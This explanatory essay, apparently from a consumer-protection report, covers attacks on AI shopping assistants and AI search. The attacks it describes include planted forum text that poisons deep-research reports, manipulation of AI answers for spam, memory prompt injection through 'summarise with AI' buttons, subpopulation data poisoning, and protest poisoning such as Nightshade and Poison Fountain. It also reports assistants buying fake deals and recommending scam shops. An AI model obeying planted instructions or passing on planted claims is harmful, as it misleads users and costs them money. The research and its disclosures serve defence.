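Ana can lose money even if the product is good. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave AI models pairs of matched products and added one sentence of sales talk to one of them, such as a claim about how many customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences looked equally strong, each winning at least 95% of the choices, but they were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price. On a $100 product, the strongest sentence could cost Ana about $21. They tested the full set of sentences only on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and other models reacted differently.

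Newer models vary a lot too. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on 6,156 shopping runs by nine models. Only Claude Opus never bought an obviously fake deal. If every model did the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

Sellers can also appeal to assistants honestly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), one AI model rewrote a product's description to attract another model, and was told not to invent features. This is advertising, but it becomes evasion when the seller tries to make the assistant give a wrong answer, for example by inventing a sales figure.

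### Planted content in answers to the public

Alex Rivlin, an estate broker in Las Vegas, looked up a cruise line's telephone number to book a shuttle. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, gave him a scammer's number, and within 24 hours he found fraudulent charges on his credit card, according to Jacobs in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a similar case involving the delivery service Swiggy Instamart, which has no telephone line. Both cases come from victims' accounts rather than tests. Scammers planted fake helpline numbers long before AI search, so the same numbers might have deceived some people through ordinary search results.

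Tests with harmless falsehoods show the effect of planted text more clearly. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in April 2024, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all treated "bixonimania" as a real disease, though scientists had invented it as a test. Later systems have failed similar tests. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain wrote on his website that he was a champion hot-dog eater, and by the next day ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* adds that the BBC found similar tactics in information about medical supplements and retirement.

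Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its definition of spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land (2026) points out that the change applied existing rules to AI answers and added no new ones. It is still unclear how Google will tell a paid mention of a product from a sincere one.

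Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search services on the live web. They used ordinary accounts to publish 27 articles on sites that these services often cite. Within a week, eight services had cited an article about a made-up concept, but only three had cited one about a made-up product. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The effect was strongest on subjects nobody else had written about, where Russian propaganda also does best.

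The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. In matched comparisons, a single article on a favoured site always showed up first, while 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week. Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing service $14 to promote another invented topic. The marketer produced 13 posts, and one AI search service cited them within an hour. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the affected companies.

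Ana's case is closest to an experiment by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents run many searches and write a report with sources. The researchers found that these agents often return to the same few forum pages, whatever the exact question. They intercepted the search results of three open-source agents and added about 13 words about an invented product or business to one page per topic, without changing the live web. Between 22% and 37% of the reports then mentioned the invention. When they repeated the test on one agent with 460 questions about supplements, 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

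The supplement test followed reports from forum moderators that people were already trying this attack. Some forums have since changed how they moderate posts. Zhang and colleagues found no filter that reliably caught the added text, which was more fluent than most genuine comments. Having the agent ignore forums stopped the attack and lowered the reports' average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that this score may not capture what readers lose when an agent leaves out other people's first-hand experience.

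Some companies try to plant instructions in the memory that an AI assistant carries from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) examined links in emails over 60 days and found 50 such attempts by 31 companies. A button on a web page offered to summarise the page with AI. It opened the reader's assistant with a request already typed in, which also told the assistant to favour the company in future. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft calls this "poisoning", but under the definitions used here it is prompt injection, because the model's parameters don't change. Microsoft has added protections to its Copilot assistant and could no longer reproduce some of the earlier behaviour. It didn't measure how many people's assistants had stored the instructions.

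A chatbot can also send shoppers to a bad site even when nobody has attacked it. The company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating a retailer, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Of the answers that showed such a shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. The test doesn't show whether the shops had written their pages to fool chatbots or the chatbots chose badly, though the difference hardly matters to someone who has paid a fake shop.

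### Why the harm is unequal

In Podqi's test, small brands were the most likely to lose their place to a scam site, perhaps because reliable text about them is scarcer. An attacker can also target a group deliberately. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a form of data poisoning that makes a model fail for one part of the population and work normally for everyone else. The victims' inputs need no trigger, so a filter has nothing unusual to detect in them. The paper also proves that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop such an attack.

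An attack that harms only a small group of users barely changes a model's average accuracy. Suppose a model makes errors on 3% of inputs, and an attack adds 50 percentage points to the error rate of a group that makes up 2% of users. The overall error rate rises by 0.02 × 50, or one percentage point, to 4%. In a test of 1,000 inputs, that means about 40 errors instead of 30. Chance alone typically moves the count by about five, so an engineer might dismiss the change as bad luck. But the test contains about 20 inputs from the group, and an engineer who counted those separately would easily notice the rise from about one error to about eleven.

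To count them separately, the engineer has to know which group to look at. *Fragile Giants* (2024) reports that the attack is more effective when it selects victims by how similarly the model represents them. These people may share no obvious trait, such as age or postcode, that would help them find one another. Groups also differ in how easy they are to harm. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites an experiment on census records in which the loss of accuracy differed by as much as 44% among ten groups.

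The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in 2026 had a similar effect, though it was not designed to attack a group. One of its triggers was a file path containing a company's name, so people who worked with that company's files were most at risk.

Defences can be unequal too. In 2021, Han Xu and colleagues examined an adversarially trained image classifier. It correctly labelled 93% of ordinary car pictures and 67% of those under attack. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. If a face recognition system had similar gaps between groups of customers, it would protect some groups less than others and make more errors on them.

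### Why consumers rarely notice, and can seldom prove it

Ana doesn't see the answer she would have got without the planted comments, and if the supplement is a real product, nothing about the recommendation looks wrong.

People are poor at noticing when an assistant steers them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue with a random fifth of the titles sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, the share choosing a sponsored title fell to 40.7%, and the share noticing bias fell to 14.6%. Clear "Sponsored" labels and a warning in advance did not significantly change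 what people chose.

The chatbot's operator steered the participants in this experiment, so it wasn't an attack. But when an outsider steers an assistant, the user gets no more clues than when the operator does it, and there is no label. Most participants who had wanted to keep their book still wanted it after learning about the promotion, which suggests that many didn't feel cheated. An e-book is a cheap and harmless purchase, though, and people might react differently to being steered to a bad pension.

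Checking the sources helps less than it should. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) ran 55,393 popular searches and found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so a user who looks further down the page may not find the source of a claim. On average, though, the cited sites were more credible than those in the ordinary results. Cited pages can also disappear. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, kept citing one of Liu and colleagues' articles for at least four days after they had deleted it, so a user who followed the link would have found nothing.

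Even with complete records, it can be impossible to prove that the attack changed one person's answer. Suppose an assistant normally recommends a certain supplement in 20% of relevant answers, and planted comments raise this to 30%. Of every 30 people who receive the recommendation, 20 would have received it anyway, so the chance that the attack changed Ana's answer is one in three. A court that requires this chance to be more than half would reject her claim and everyone else's, although the attack misled ten of every hundred people who asked. On this kind of evidence, nobody could win unless the attack had more than doubled the recommendation rate. Proof is much easier when the product is imaginary, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, because no honest source would have mentioned it.

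### What the new EU liability rules cover

A new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 for products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer has to compensate people for certain kinds of damage caused by a defect in its product, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product.

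Under the changed rules, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the damage. It also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This could help someone who can't explain how a model works, but not necessarily Ana,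 whose one-in-three chance isn't "likely" either.

Her larger difficulty is that the directive covers only some kinds of loss: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination.

| Affected party | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
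| Ana | The price of a useless supplement | No |
| Ana's father | Illness caused by the pills | Yes, if a defect in the assistant caused it |
| The honest supplement maker | Lost sales | No |
| A user whose agent obeys an injected instruction to delete family photos | Lost data | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| A loan applicant refused by a poisoned model | No loan | No |

So the bystander has a better claim than the user. He may still lose, because the directive's introductory text says that information is not a product, and the developer could argue that a bad recommendation is only information. The bystander's lawyer could reply that this assistant placed an order, and that the defect was in software that couldn't distinguish a planted comment from evidence. Courts have not yet decided such cases.

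Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That should be a weak defence for prompt injection, which developers know about but can't fully prevent. Free open-source software developed outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

People with other losses must rely on other laws. Ana could complain about misleading advertising, but the seller may be anonymous or abroad. EU law lets approved consumer groups bring such cases for many people at once, which is more practical than thousands of separate claims for $21 each.

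### What consumer groups have asked for

Consumer advocates were demanding AI security well before AI assistants could make purchases. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, published guidelines in 2018 that oblige institutions to protect their AI systems against cyber threats and to establish where their data came from. BEUC, which represents national consumer organisations across Europe, included safety, security and robustness in a list of AI rights for consumers in 2019.

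BEUC's later campaign was mostly about the burden of proof. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, on liability for AI, which would have made it easier to sue a company that was at fault. BEUC objected that consumers would still have to prove the fault, which is close to impossible for someone who can't examine how the system works. It wanted companies to bear more of that burden. Industry associations also opposed the proposal, arguing that it duplicated the AI Act and the new product liability rules and would create legal uncertainty. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

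The industry's argument about duplication is fair for physical injuries but not for the loan applicant, because the product rules exclude the applicant's loss and the AI Act provides for fines but no compensation. Technology companies also warned that strict liability for software would raise costs and discourage new products, but Ana and her father already bear some of those costs.

ANEC, which represents consumers when European bodies write technical standards, has argued that standards should settle technical questions and leave fundamental rights to lawmakers. Deciding how much data poisoning a loan model must withstand involves both technical questions and rights. Measuring the resistance is a technical task, but a pass mark based on the average customer would allow large errors for a group that makes up 2% of customers. Consumers International, a worldwide federation, made fair and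 responsible AI the theme of World Consumer Rights Day in 2024. The campaign's concerns included misinformation, privacy and discrimination.

Consumer Reports, a US organisation best known for testing cars and appliances, has begun to test AI. In 2025 it examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying someone's voice without permission. Cloning a voice this way misuses a model rather than attacking it, but the same kind of testing would suit shopping assistants. A consumer group could plant harmless content in a simulated web, as Zhang and colleagues did, and publish how often it misled each assistant. Consumer Reports is also working with Stanford University on "loyal agents", which would have to put the user's interests ahead of a seller's. Loyalty alone wouldn't have protected Ana, because her assistant may have been working on her behalf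 when it accepted the comments as true.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data to defend themselves. Researchers at the University of Chicago have released two free tools for artists, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. Glaze slightly alters pictures so that a model trained on them can't easily copy the artist's style. Nightshade alters pictures so that the model learns something false, for example that a dog looks like a cat, although people still see a dog. This method is called clean-label poisoning, and an attacker would use it too.

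Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, has a broader aim. Its organisers want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. They ask website owners to add hidden links to a supply of faulty code, so that programs that collect training data will pick it up. They argue that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, one organiser said that the members work for major US AI companies.

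The case for self-defence is strongest for Glaze. An artist changes only her own pictures, anyone can still look at them, and the harm falls on people who train a model to imitate her. She may have no better remedy, since lawsuits are slow and many companies never asked her permission. Nightshade's developers give a similar reason. They want to make using unlicensed pictures more expensive than paying artists.

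Some writers compare such poisoning to Rosa Parks's civil disobedience, a comparison that Wilkowski (2026) reports with some doubt in *AI poisoning*. Parks acted openly and was arrested, whereas Poison Fountain's members are anonymous. If they succeeded, many people who had no part in the training would suffer. If a model learned to write faulty code, a hospital that used it might get unreliable software, and its patients would be bystanders, like Ana's father. TechRadar, in the headline of *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Poisoning could also hurt small developers more than the large companies it targets, which can afford better filters.

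The force of this objection depends on whether the poison works. Nightshade's developers reported that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what an image generator of the time produced for a chosen word. That is plausible because even a huge dataset may contain few pictures of any one thing. But the protection may not last. Wilkowski cites researchers who got around tools like Glaze with steps as simple as enlarging a picture, and who warn that such tools give artists a false sense of safety. An artist has to choose a protection when she publishes, but someone copying her work can keep trying different methods afterwards. In 2025, another group presented LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade's changes 99.98% of the time and could remove them.

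Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has damaged a commercial model. Its faulty code is mixed with a great deal of working code, which greatly limits the damage according to the theory of Halder and colleagues. Developers can also test code by running it, which they can't do with a painting. The project might do more damage in a rarely used programming language, where good examples are scarce. The few programmers who use that language would then be the most likely to notice, rather than the companies that collected the data.
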